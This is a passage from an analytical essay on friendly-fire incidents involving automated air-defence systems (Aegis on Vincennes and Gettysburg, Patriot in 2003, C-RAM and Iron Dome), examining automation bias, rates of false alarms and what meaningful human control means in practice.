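| Route | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway | Off the usual centreline and turning to attack |

The last row is less clear-cut than the others. The airliner really was more than three miles from the centre of the airway, and Rogers had usually seen airliners keep close to the centre, but the plane was still well inside the airway.

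The Pentagon repeated some of these mistakes in its first public account. Crowe said that the aircraft was diving, outside its normal corridor and flying at over 500 mph, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

#### Why the crew thought the airliner was descending

Fogarty's main explanation was that, once the crew believed an F-14 was attacking, at least one sailor may have unconsciously fitted what he saw to that belief. The inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also suggested a simpler mistake, that the sailor may have read out only the distance, which was falling, and his listeners may have taken it for altitude.

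Rogers rejected the psychological explanation. According to *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992), he pointed out that five people at separate consoles remembered the aircraft descending. He also quoted a medical team that had visited the ship and thought it highly implausible that so many people would misread their displays in the same way.

The tapes weaken this argument. One supervisor firmly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea. Others remembered similar figures and may also have misremembered when they saw them. But this cannot explain the reports Rogers heard before he fired.

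A third explanation is that Aegis swapped the airliner's track number with that of an American A-6 attack aircraft. Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain, proposed this in a master's thesis that Roberts describes. The A-6 was descending, so a sailor who believed he was watching the airliner could have reported the A-6's descent.

The inquiry's timeline partly supports this idea. The airliner was first track 4474 and then became track 4131. At 06:52 an operator briefly selected 4474 and got data for an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two members of the crew later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, though it never flew that fast. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but someone could still have looked up 4474.

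There is also evidence against the swapped-number explanation. The aircraft on track 4474 was at 11,900 feet when the operator selected it, far above the altitudes that most of the crew remembered. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, said the console of the sailor making the reports would have shown a steady climb. Swapped numbers may have added to the confusion, but the published evidence does not show that they caused the shootdown.

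### Whether correct information would have saved the airliner

Fogarty concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on what the Aegis system recorded. Crowe disagreed. He thought that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained an unidentified possible enemy, closing on the ship and ignoring warnings, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe also doubted that the report of a descent had decided whether Rogers fired, while Crist thought it "may have been pivotal".

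Rogers's own behaviour supports Crist's view. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, he already believed it was an F-14, but he chose to wait. By 10 miles, he had also heard that it was diving. The decision would have been hard at that distance anyway, but a correct report that the aircraft was climbing would have given him a reason to keep waiting.

The captain of USS Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it harmless, based on its course, the lack of radar signals and the limited ability of an F-14 to attack ships. Two of his crew had identified it as a regular civilian flight. The comparison is only partial, because the airliner was not heading for Sides and a wrong judgment would have been less dangerous for her captain than for Rogers.

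The inquiry accepted that the crew had made mistakes but blamed neither them nor Aegis. Crist had sent the air defence adviser a private letter of censure, but the defence secretary withdrew it on Crowe's advice. Press reports before publication had been harsher on the crew. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the investigation faulted the operators rather than the system.

The Vincennes crew's mistakes can't be neatly separated from the design of Aegis. Fogarty found that the system "functioned as designed", but he asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF unit follow a selected track. Both changes addressed mistakes the crew had made. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, uses Vincennes to argue that the causes of such accidents can go back decades, to software that contractors wrote with little input from the sailors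 who would use it.

Rogers's pursuit of the gunboats also mattered, because it brought him close to a busy civilian airport and left little time to identify any aircraft that took off. Roberts notes later evidence that Vincennes was inside Iranian waters, and journalists who investigated the case blamed an overeager captain. Fogarty and Crowe defended the attack on the boats, which had fired on the ship's helicopter. Even if the attack was justified, it contributed to the shortage of time that was later used to excuse the mistake.

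### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024 (22 December in the Red Sea), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18F jets returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet and fell into the sea. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

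The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The Houthis were attacking with missiles and drones that night, a few hours after American strikes on Yemen. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes an official as saying the ships had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, with reports of more drones in the air. Jets also fly low towards a carrier when landing, so flight operations had put friendly aircraft on roughly the path an attacking missile would take.

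#### Faults the watch did not know about

IFF, which identifies friendly aircraft, and Link 16, which shares their positions, should have helped the crew tell a jet from a missile. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, both had been failing for some time. The IFF display sometimes showed old information or failed to match a reply to the right track. Link 16 had dropped out repeatedly, including for about three hours that evening.

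The operators on duty did not know that IFF was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they had just taken over from another shift and saw the returning jets as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have shown they were friendly.

The crew had also reduced the coverage of Gettysburg's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar. These problems left the crew with fewer ways to notice that the picture was wrong, though they did not force anyone to fire.

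Gettysburg's watch also misunderstood the plan and thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Air Force Times's detailed account of the 152-page investigation. Earlier in the evening, commanders had reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain enough that he called his superiors. He was in charge of air defence for the whole group, but his ship had taken no part in planning the strikes.

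This was partly because Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the strike group. Its officers and the carrier's had had little chance to learn how the other crew worked or to find flaws in their shared procedures.

#### Nearly five minutes without an order to stop

The carrier strike group also had a chance to intervene. At 23:25 GMT its legal officer saw symbols for friendly aircraft where the system had shown an enemy missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

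The officer running the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The second missile followed the first within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have come too late to prevent the near miss. But the crew could have fired again in the remaining minutes. The War Zone also reports that Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

#### The Navy's findings

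The investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent", and that people at several levels could have prevented it. They wrote that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover. The Navy had removed him from command in January 2025, about a month after the accident. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he too had failed by not recognising how much risk had built up in the strike group.

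U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises the causes as too little joint training, poor teamwork across the strike group and too little support for the captain from his crew. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. Officers who briefed reporters the same day said that the IFF problem affected other ships as well, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the accident on fixing faults in Aegis. The press release gives a fair account of the human failures but omits that the crew had been working with an unreliable display.

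### Human control in the two cases

In both cases the captain, not an automatic weapon, decided to fire. Rogers turned a key to release the missiles after an operator had asked for confirmation of the order and pressed a separate firing button. His ship's one working Phalanx was in automatic mode but had a "hold fire" command set. The Gettysburg investigation likewise treats the shots as the captain's decision. Both ships had human control if the term means only that a person must approve each attack.

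Approval alone is too weak a test, because it protects people only if the person giving it has a reasonable chance of noticing a mistake. Rogers did exercise judgement, since he let the aircraft come closer than the range at which he had planned to fire. But he depended on what others told him and had little time to check it. Gettysburg's captain depended on a tactical picture that his crew did not know was unreliable.

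The explanation that the machine misled the captain fits Gettysburg much better than Vincennes. On Vincennes, the main system had the right altitude and IFF reply, but the crew reported something else. They needed to pay more attention to their consoles. On Gettysburg, the system failed to show the jets as friendly, and the crew believed it when they needed to doubt it. Investigators blamed a "false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, which is close to automation bias.

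Telling crews to trust the system more, or less, would therefore not solve both problems. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares Aegis with the Army's Patriot missile system, finds that training and procedures strongly affect how people use such tools, but that accidents remain possible under stress. Crews also need to know which information is reliable at that moment and have a second way to check it.

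Work argues that software might have prevented the Vincennes shootdown by combining the data more effectively, whereas Bode and Watts use the same case as evidence that automation has eroded human control. Work's argument is plausible for the aircraft's altitude, which a computer could have compared with the crew's reports. It is less convincing for the aircraft's identity, since the radar could not tell an Airbus from a fighter. On Gettysburg, software that relied on the same faulty IFF and Link 16 data could have repeated the crew's mistake.

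The Navy also judged the two captains differently. In 1988 it found that Rogers had acted prudently given what he had been told. In the Gettysburg case it measured the decision against all the information available to the captain, including the equipment faults he could have understood and dealt with earlier. The second standard is stricter, but it suits a system that depends so much on preparation. Nobody on Gettysburg could have repaired IFF in the last minute before the launch, but the outgoing shift could have told the incoming one that it was broken.

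## Patriot missile batteries and friendly fire since 2003

Patriot is a land-based missile system that the US Army uses against aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. Like Aegis, it covers a wide area where friendly aircraft often fly. A crew has far less time to deal with a ballistic missile than with an airliner. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. In one case, the officer whose order led to the launch apparently did not mean to fire.

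### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where a small crew watches what the radar tracks. The battery reports to a battalion headquarters, and an Air Force authority above the battalion controls permission to fire. Hawley (2017) describes the system in *Patriot Wars*. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

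The system and its crew have to determine what kind of object each track is and whose it is. As in other air defence systems, the computer classifies the object mainly by how it moves. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early, coasts in a high arc and falls steeply at great speed. A cruise missile flies low and fairly level, much like a small aircraft. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's signals, so it comes straight at the battery. Aircraft sometimes move in similar ways. For example, a jet descending to an airfield behind the battery may also come towards the radar at high speed.

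A Patriot battery has to determine what an object is and whether it is hostile. Identification friend or foe (IFF) helps with the second question, but the answer to the first can settle both. If only the enemy is firing ballistic missiles, the crew can infer that anything Patriot classifies as one is hostile. IFF won't necessarily correct the mistake when Patriot classifies a friendly jet as a missile, because a jet with a failed transponder gives no reply, and crews expect none from a missile.

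### Semi-automatic and automatic modes

Patriot has the two modes common in air defence. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the operator can only veto launches. An operator can also abort a missile in flight if there is time to realise that something is wrong.

An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American nuclear missile defence system, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where few friendly objects would be in the way and commanders would accept very high risks. Patriot uses this logic at lower altitudes, where the air is more crowded and the environment is much less structured.

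Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all or nothing. Once it is on, operators can do little to influence the computer's decisions except stop a shot. He also calls the logic "brittle", meaning it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. His early studies suggested the mode was unsuitable against ordinary air threats, and when Patriot entered service in 1984, official guidance was not to use it.

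Ballistic missiles changed that. If one ignores air resistance and the short time the engine burns, a missile on its most efficient path takes about √(2*R*/*g*) seconds to arrive, where *R* is the distance it covers in metres and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For a missile launched from 150 km away:

flight time ≈ √(2 × 150,000 / 9.8) ≈ 175 seconds

An aircraft at 250 m/s would take ten minutes to cover the same distance. The crew cannot use all of the 175 seconds, since the radar must first find the missile and the interceptor needs time to reach it. Crews had even less time in 2003 because, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, the coalition wanted to hit missiles at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads.

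From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and crews first did so in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley accepts that this required more automation than the semi-automatic mode offered. But he objects that the Army came home overconfident and began to rely on the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports that crews had nearly fired on friendly aircraft.

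### The Tornado

In 2003, the Army assigned Patriot crews to defend against ballistic missiles and allowed them to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, but gave them no general role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board. This restriction protected friendly jets only if Patriot classified them correctly.

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, a US Patriot battery destroyed an RAF Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. Both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died.

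Caplin (2004), then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado while following its self-defence rules, and that the failure of the jet's IFF had contributed. The Register (2004) quotes another factor, Patriot's "wide classification criteria" for anti-radiation missiles, which were loose enough to fit a jet returning to base. FlightGlobal (2004) adds that the IFF had probably lost power but seemed to the crew to be working normally.

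FlightGlobal also says the battery was working in "autonomous mode", which it connects to the battery's communications equipment. The term seems to mean that the battery had no direct link to headquarters, not that the weapon chose its own target. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes the crew as inexperienced and without direct communications.

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, explained the shootdown more narrowly. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that CENTCOM attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. But a failed transponder can't make a jet look like an anti-radiation missile. The loose criteria caused the misidentification, and the transponder failure removed a check that might have caught it. The British explanation is more convincing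 because it covers both.

Official accounts say that the crew fired, so a person probably approved this shot. That person had to decide quickly, believing that a missile was heading for the battery's own radar, and had little information beyond the system's classification. If the crew followed procedures, much of the responsibility lies with the people who wrote the criteria and the self-defence rules before the war.

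### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports another incident, in which an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery's radar that was tracking the aircraft by mistake. The Defense Science Board says the pilot's side believed the battery was an enemy missile system. The pilot therefore seems to have made a mistake similar to Patriot's, by treating behaviour that fitted a threat as proof of one, even though a person made this decision without any automatic mode.

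### The false missile and the F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They kept batteries in automatic mode but ordered the launchers put in standby. Patriot could still track targets and prepare engagements, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

In April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the system fired from the first available launcher.

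The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears its target and destroys the target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, and the interceptor hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

The precaution failed because returning a launcher to ready in automatic mode had the same effect as deciding to fire, although it was supposed to come before that decision. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. A separate command to fire would have given the crew the chance to check again that commanders wanted them to have.

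According to the Defense Science Board's summary, Patriot classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, while in Hawley's account the track was false and never belonged to the aircraft. Tighter criteria could stop Patriot from misclassifying a jet as a missile but might do nothing about a false track that behaves just like one. The Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

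An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because he thought the board was judging with hindsight and the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. He also doubted that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Patriot batteries did not fire again during the war, so there were no more friendly-fire shootdowns by Patriot. But a ballistic missile would often have arrived before a crew could get permission, so the rule gave up much of the defence against missiles to prevent another accident. Hawley notes that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

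### Why rare mistakes keep happening

Patriot did its main job very well, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Hawley counts 11 engagements in total, two of which (about 18%) hit friendly aircraft.

These results are compatible because mistakes were extremely rare compared with the number of chances to make one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days. The coalition had around 60 Patriot batteries, up to 40 of them American and 22 from four other countries. If every battery had one chance to detect each flight, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters. The Board also put the number of possible observations in the millions.

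If *p* is the chance of a mistaken shootdown in one encounter and *N* is the number of encounters, the expected number of shootdowns is *Np*. The chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−*Np*)

If each encounter carried a one-in-a-million chance of a shootdown, 2.5 million encounters would produce an average of 2.5 shootdowns, and the chance of at least one would be 92%. If the system were ten times safer, the chance would still be 22%. The formula assumes that encounters are independent, which isn't quite true, because a broken transponder, for instance, can stay broken as a jet passes several batteries. The figures are only a rough guide, but they show why a system that almost never errs can still shoot down friendly aircraft in a short war.

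The ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles, which the Board put at 4,000 to 1, also affects how much a crew should trust an alarm. If Patriot correctly flagged all nine missiles but also mistook a small share of the 41,000 flights for missiles, most of its alarms could be false.

| Flights wrongly flagged | Expected false alarms | Share of all alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
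| 1 in 20,000 | 2 | 19% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

The middle row roughly matches the number of friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down. The true rate of false alarms may have been higher, since crews could have caught some before firing.

If the enemy had fired 200 missiles and there had still been two false alarms, only 1% of alarms would have been false. A crew could reasonably trust the same system much more in that war. The Board similarly said that operating Patriot largely automatically would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to Iraq, where nearly everything in the air was friendly.

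The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to repair Mode IV, the version of IFF then in use, and to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Mode IV had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and the Board remained "puzzled" that nobody had made a lasting repair. Better communications were also important, because the links between Patriot and other systems were so poor that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

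### Training and uncritical trust

Giving operators more control helps only if they know when to use it. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The laboratory assigned Hawley to find out what had gone wrong.

Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared its crews to supervise it. After the 1991 war, the Army had reduced crews' training and experience levels. The remaining training focused mostly on certifying soldiers to join a crew. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley argues that such training makes people brittle in much the same way as the software, because they can follow a procedure but struggle when the situation does not fit it.

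In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. The official requirement for "positive human control" did little to prevent this, because nobody had clearly defined it and people could claim to meet it by putting someone at the console. Hawley has come to doubt that any training can make supervision fully reliable. People are bad at watching a system that nearly always works, and slow to take over when it fails.

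Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper and clearly feels that it ignored him. But the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, so the central criticism does not depend on him alone. *Machine Failing* focuses more on how the military buys weapons and develops software, which is consistent with Hawley's account of a firing mode inherited from Safeguard.

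The evidence is weaker on how much difference better training would have made. Nobody knows how many friendly aircraft a more sceptical crew, or one using semi-automatic mode, would have shot down under the same conditions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have needed a better way to check the classification as well as more willingness to doubt it.

Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was accepting that Patriot can be wrong. The Army added oversight to the decision to fire and put situations like those of 2003 into the training, which now teaches operators how to question the system's classification. But as of 2017, it had not made training much longer, and soldiers were still moving to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Crews still made similar mistakes in operational tests, particularly when something unscripted happened.

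Hawley would keep the automatic mode, because in a saturation attack an operator who trusts it too little may delay shots that the defence needs. He wants crews to practise on difficult cases and learn through experience when the system is reliable and when it needs closer checking. The false-alarm figures support this approach, since the right amount of trust depends on what else is in the sky.

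### Suspected cases in Ukraine and Kuwait

Since 2003, people have suspected Patriot batteries of shooting down other friendly aircraft, but on less evidence. Ukraine lost an F-16 on 26 August 2024 during a large Russian missile and drone attack, and its pilot, Oleksii Mes, died. Within days, Mariana Bezuhla, a member of Ukraine's parliament, blamed a Ukrainian Patriot battery, but her accusation does not establish the cause. The military opened an inquiry.

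Patriot probably did not shoot down the three US F-15E fighters lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, although it was suspected early on. The fighters went down at about 7 a.m. local time, on the third day of the American war against Iran, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot them down during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a port there the day before.

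The phrase "air defenses" can cover both missile batteries and fighters, and CENTCOM did not say which it meant. On 5 March 2026, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* said that the "general consensus" pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot and linked the shootdown to fears about AI weapons. But the article also included reasons to doubt the Patriot explanation, noting that an F-15 looks very different from a ballistic missile on military sensors and mentioning a Wall Street Journal report that blamed a Kuwaiti fighter.

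Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* summarises a report that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the case no longer thought ground fire was the most likely cause. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested a heat-seeking missile with a fairly small warhead, fired from behind. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* found that the damage to one jet was consistent with an attack from the air.

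Later evidence also pointed to a fighter. In *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, Valduga (2026) wrote in late September that experts' analysis of images indicated an F/A-18's missile had hit at least one of the jets, but that the misidentification had still not been fully explained. The October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still relied on CENTCOM's statement from March. A fighter is therefore the more likely cause, but no published inquiry has confirmed this.

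The account in which ground operators shot down the jets has nevertheless persisted. Laird's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* describes Kuwaiti operators who mistook the jets for Iranian threats on a cluttered radar picture. Patriot batteries shot down friendly jets in the same region in 2003, which makes this account easy to believe but is not evidence of what caused the new incident. The British findings on the 2003 Tornado shootdown took more than a year to appear, and published accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown still differ.

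If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, changes to Patriot's software would not prevent a repeat. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (The Aviationist, 2026) notes that both types of aircraft carry IFF, so investigators would need to explain why the pilot did not identify the F-15Es. The former fighter pilot said that when IFF gives no friendly reply, the next step is to identify the aircraft by sight. It is not publicly known whether the F-15Es' IFF was on or whether the Kuwaiti pilot was acting on bad information from the ground, so automation could still have contributed even if no automatic weapon fired.

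On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. In a preliminary assessment, CENTCOM blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The pilot survived. CENTCOM is still investigating and has not said how the other aircraft came to target the F-16.

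## Intercepting rockets and anti-tank missiles on land

A Patriot crew's hardest task is telling a missile from a friendly jet. Identifying targets is easier for weapons that shoot down mortar shells, unguided rockets and anti-tank missiles, because hardly anything friendly moves the way those targets do. These weapons differ greatly in how much time they leave a person to act. The flight times below are rough estimates that ignore air resistance and assume an anti-tank missile flies at a steady 300 m/s.

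| Weapon | Example of a target | Time from launch to impact | Operator's part in each shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based Phalanx (as used in Iraq) | Mortar shell from 3.5 km | 35 seconds | Approves it after checking for aircraft |
| Iron Dome | Rocket from 10 km | 45 seconds | Approves it or can stop it, depending on the mode |
| Trophy | Anti-tank missile from 100 m | A third of a second | None |

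### Phalanx on land

In May 2004 the US Army's chief of staff asked for a defence against the mortars and rockets that insurgents were firing at bases in Iraq (Rider, 2008, *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq*). The Army borrowed the Navy's Phalanx gun, put it on a trailer with its own generator and linked it to ground radars. This land version, also called Centurion, is part of a network of radars, alarms and guns known as C-RAM, for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar. The first gun reached a base in Iraq in May 2005 and shot down its first mortar round in March 2006.

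A mortar shell has no engine or wings. Once it leaves the tube, only gravity and air resistance act on it, so a computer can work out its whole path from a few radar measurements. Without air resistance, its height *t* seconds after the radar picks it up is:

height = *z* + *vt* − ½*gt*²

Here *z* is the shell's height at that moment, *v* is its upward speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. An aircraft's wings hold it up, so its height does not normally follow this curve. Extending the curve forwards gives the point of impact, and extending it backwards gives the mortar's position. "We know where it's going to land, and where it came from," a sergeant at Basra said in DVIDS's *Soldiers Scan Skies for Mortars, Rockets* (2009).

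This is a much better test than the speed and heading that Phalanx uses at sea, which a friendly jet can easily match. It might not reject an electronic false track like the one that set off a Patriot launch in 2003, but a system using it should rarely confuse a shell with a helicopter.

#### Clearing the sky behind the target

The greater danger on land comes from the gun's own bullets. Most rounds in a burst miss. At sea they fall into the water, but around Baghdad they would have landed on the base or on the people living next to it. The land version therefore fires explosive rounds that, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*, destroy themselves if they don't hit anything. They do so about 2.3 km from the gun, less than half the distance a naval round can travel. This partly addresses the problem behind the USS El Paso accident, in which stray rounds hit another ship, but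 some fragments and whatever remains of the shell still fall.

Self-destruction does not protect aircraft within those 2.3 km, and helicopters and transport planes flew in and out of the bases. The Army restricted each gun to a set zone of fire. The C-RAM programme's director told Rider that the system had also automatically broken off some engagements because its rounds could have endangered friendly aircraft.

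People made the last check before the guns fired. *Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors* (Brabenec, 2009) describes soldiers in an operations cell who watched the airspace and gave approval to fire, while sailors operating the gun checked that the target was not a Coalition aircraft. *Iron Shield mission forges Army, Navy bond* (Alperin, 2009) reports that in Baghdad somebody had to confirm an incoming mortar round before the gun would fire. A sergeant there used the radar data to work out the type of round, its speed and its path. Both accounts put a human in the loop, whereas SIPRI assumed that close-in weapons normally work with the human only on the loop. Crews in Iraq apparently kept more control than that assumption would suggest.

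They could do this because a mortar shell is slow. For one that leaves the tube at 200 m/s and an angle of 60 degrees:

flight time = 2 × 200 × sin 60° / 9.8 ≈ 35 seconds

The mortar shell lands about 3.5 km from where it was fired. If the gun stands beside the target and is effective out to 1.5 km, the shell comes within range about 9 seconds before impact. The radar and crew have the 26 seconds before that to detect the shell, classify it and check the sky. Rockets are harder to intercept. An instructor at Fort Sill, the Army's artillery school, compared mortar rounds to slow pitches in baseball and rockets to fast ones. A rocket on a flat path at 350 m/s would cover the same 3.5 km in 10 seconds, so approval to fire would have to come almost at once.

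Even then, the operator's decision is fairly simple. Any shell heading for the base can be assumed hostile, so the operator only has to check whether an aircraft is in the way. A crew that has been following the air traffic for the previous ten minutes will already know most of what it needs for that check when the alarm sounds.

#### How well it worked

By late March 2008 C-RAM had shot down 100 rockets and mortar rounds and given more than 1,500 local warnings, according to Rider. These figures can't be used to calculate a success rate, because most bases had no gun. In 2006 seven bases in Iraq had the alarm and one had the gun as well, according to *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, an assessment by the Pentagon's testing office. The office judged the system very effective at reducing casualties but found that crews were using improvised tactics.

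Army Recognition, a defence news site, reports that the gun could stop 70 to 80% of the rounds fired within its range. The site names no source for this figure and dates the first deployment to late 2006, months after the first interception, so the claim deserves some caution. Defense Daily reported that the gun destroyed one of five rockets at Kabul airport in August 2021. Three of the others landed outside the airfield and one landed inside without doing harm, so the gun may have stopped one of the two rockets headed for the airfield.

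Taiwan decided against buying the gun in 2020, after the Pentagon said it had no evaluation data, according to Defense Industry Daily. The lack of data is odd, because the Army had held six major demonstrations and ten smaller tests by 2008. Possibly nobody had turned the results into a formal evaluation. The Army had rushed C-RAM into use, and in 2006 it was still not an official acquisition programme. DVIDS's *Taskforce Defender conducts Pre-Action Calibration fire training exercise* (2025) shows one of the guns still in use in the Middle East that August.

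Germany's MANTIS does a similar job with six 35 mm guns, whose shells each release 152 tungsten pellets in front of the target. Once a crew activates it, MANTIS works fully automatically. Germany sent the system to Mali in 2017 without its guns, and gave both of its systems to Slovakia in 2023. MANTIS and the land-based Phalanx defend against the same shells with the same flight times, yet Phalanx crews in Iraq approved each engagement and a MANTIS crew doesn't have to. Short engagement times therefore can't fully explain why a person is left out of the decision, because armies also have some choice.

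### Iron Dome and the rockets it ignores

Israel's Iron Dome uses guided interceptor missiles to protect towns from rockets. An interceptor costs far more than a simple rocket, and many rockets fired at Israel would land in empty fields. According to SIPRI, the system estimates where each rocket will land and whether it is worth intercepting.

The system estimates where a rocket will land from the same kind of curve used to identify a mortar shell. The error in the predicted impact point is roughly the error in the measured speed multiplied by the remaining flight time. If the radar's measurement of horizontal speed is off by 2 m/s and the rocket has 30 seconds left to fly, the prediction is off by about 60 m. With an error of that size, the system can tell whether the rocket will hit a town or a desert, but not whether it will hit a house or the field behind it. The prediction improves as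 the rocket falls, but if the system waits too long to launch an interceptor, the interceptor cannot reach the rocket in time.

People have to decide beforehand which ground is worth defending, and this may be the most important decision in the process. A farmhouse or informal settlement missing from the map would count as open ground, and the system would not intercept a rocket heading for it. Aegis and Patriot crews killed people by launching missiles in error, but with Iron Dome people can also die because no missile is launched. Human approval of each shot offers little protection against this, because an operator with launches to approve may never look at the rockets that the computer has marked as harmless.

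Commanders choose whether operators must approve launches or can only veto them. SIPRI reports that the choice depends on the kind of threat, how close it is and the wider situation.

An operator has time to approve the interception of a single rocket. By the formula used for the ballistic missiles that Patriot intercepts, a rocket fired from 10 km away takes about √(2 × 10,000 / 9.8), or 45 seconds, to arrive, and one from 40 km away takes about 90 seconds. The interceptor needs part of that time to reach the rocket. But if 30 dangerous rockets from 10 km away arrive together, an operator who handles them one by one has at most 1.5 seconds for each, which is too little time to assess a launch before approving it.

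Mass attacks also use up interceptors. Suppose a battery has 40 interceptors, each with a 90% chance of success, and 100 rockets arrive, 30 of them heading for built-up areas. If the battery fires once at each of those 30 and ignores the rest, it destroys 27 on average and has ten interceptors left. If it fired once at every rocket in order of arrival, it would run out with 60 rockets still incoming.

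If the enemy launches 200 rockets in the same proportions, 60 are dangerous and the battery can engage only 40. It destroys 36, so 24 get through. The equipment works as well as before, but eight times as many rockets hit built-up areas. Somebody also has to decide which places go undefended. A commander can set those priorities before the attack, but during it there would be little time to do more than let the computer apply them.

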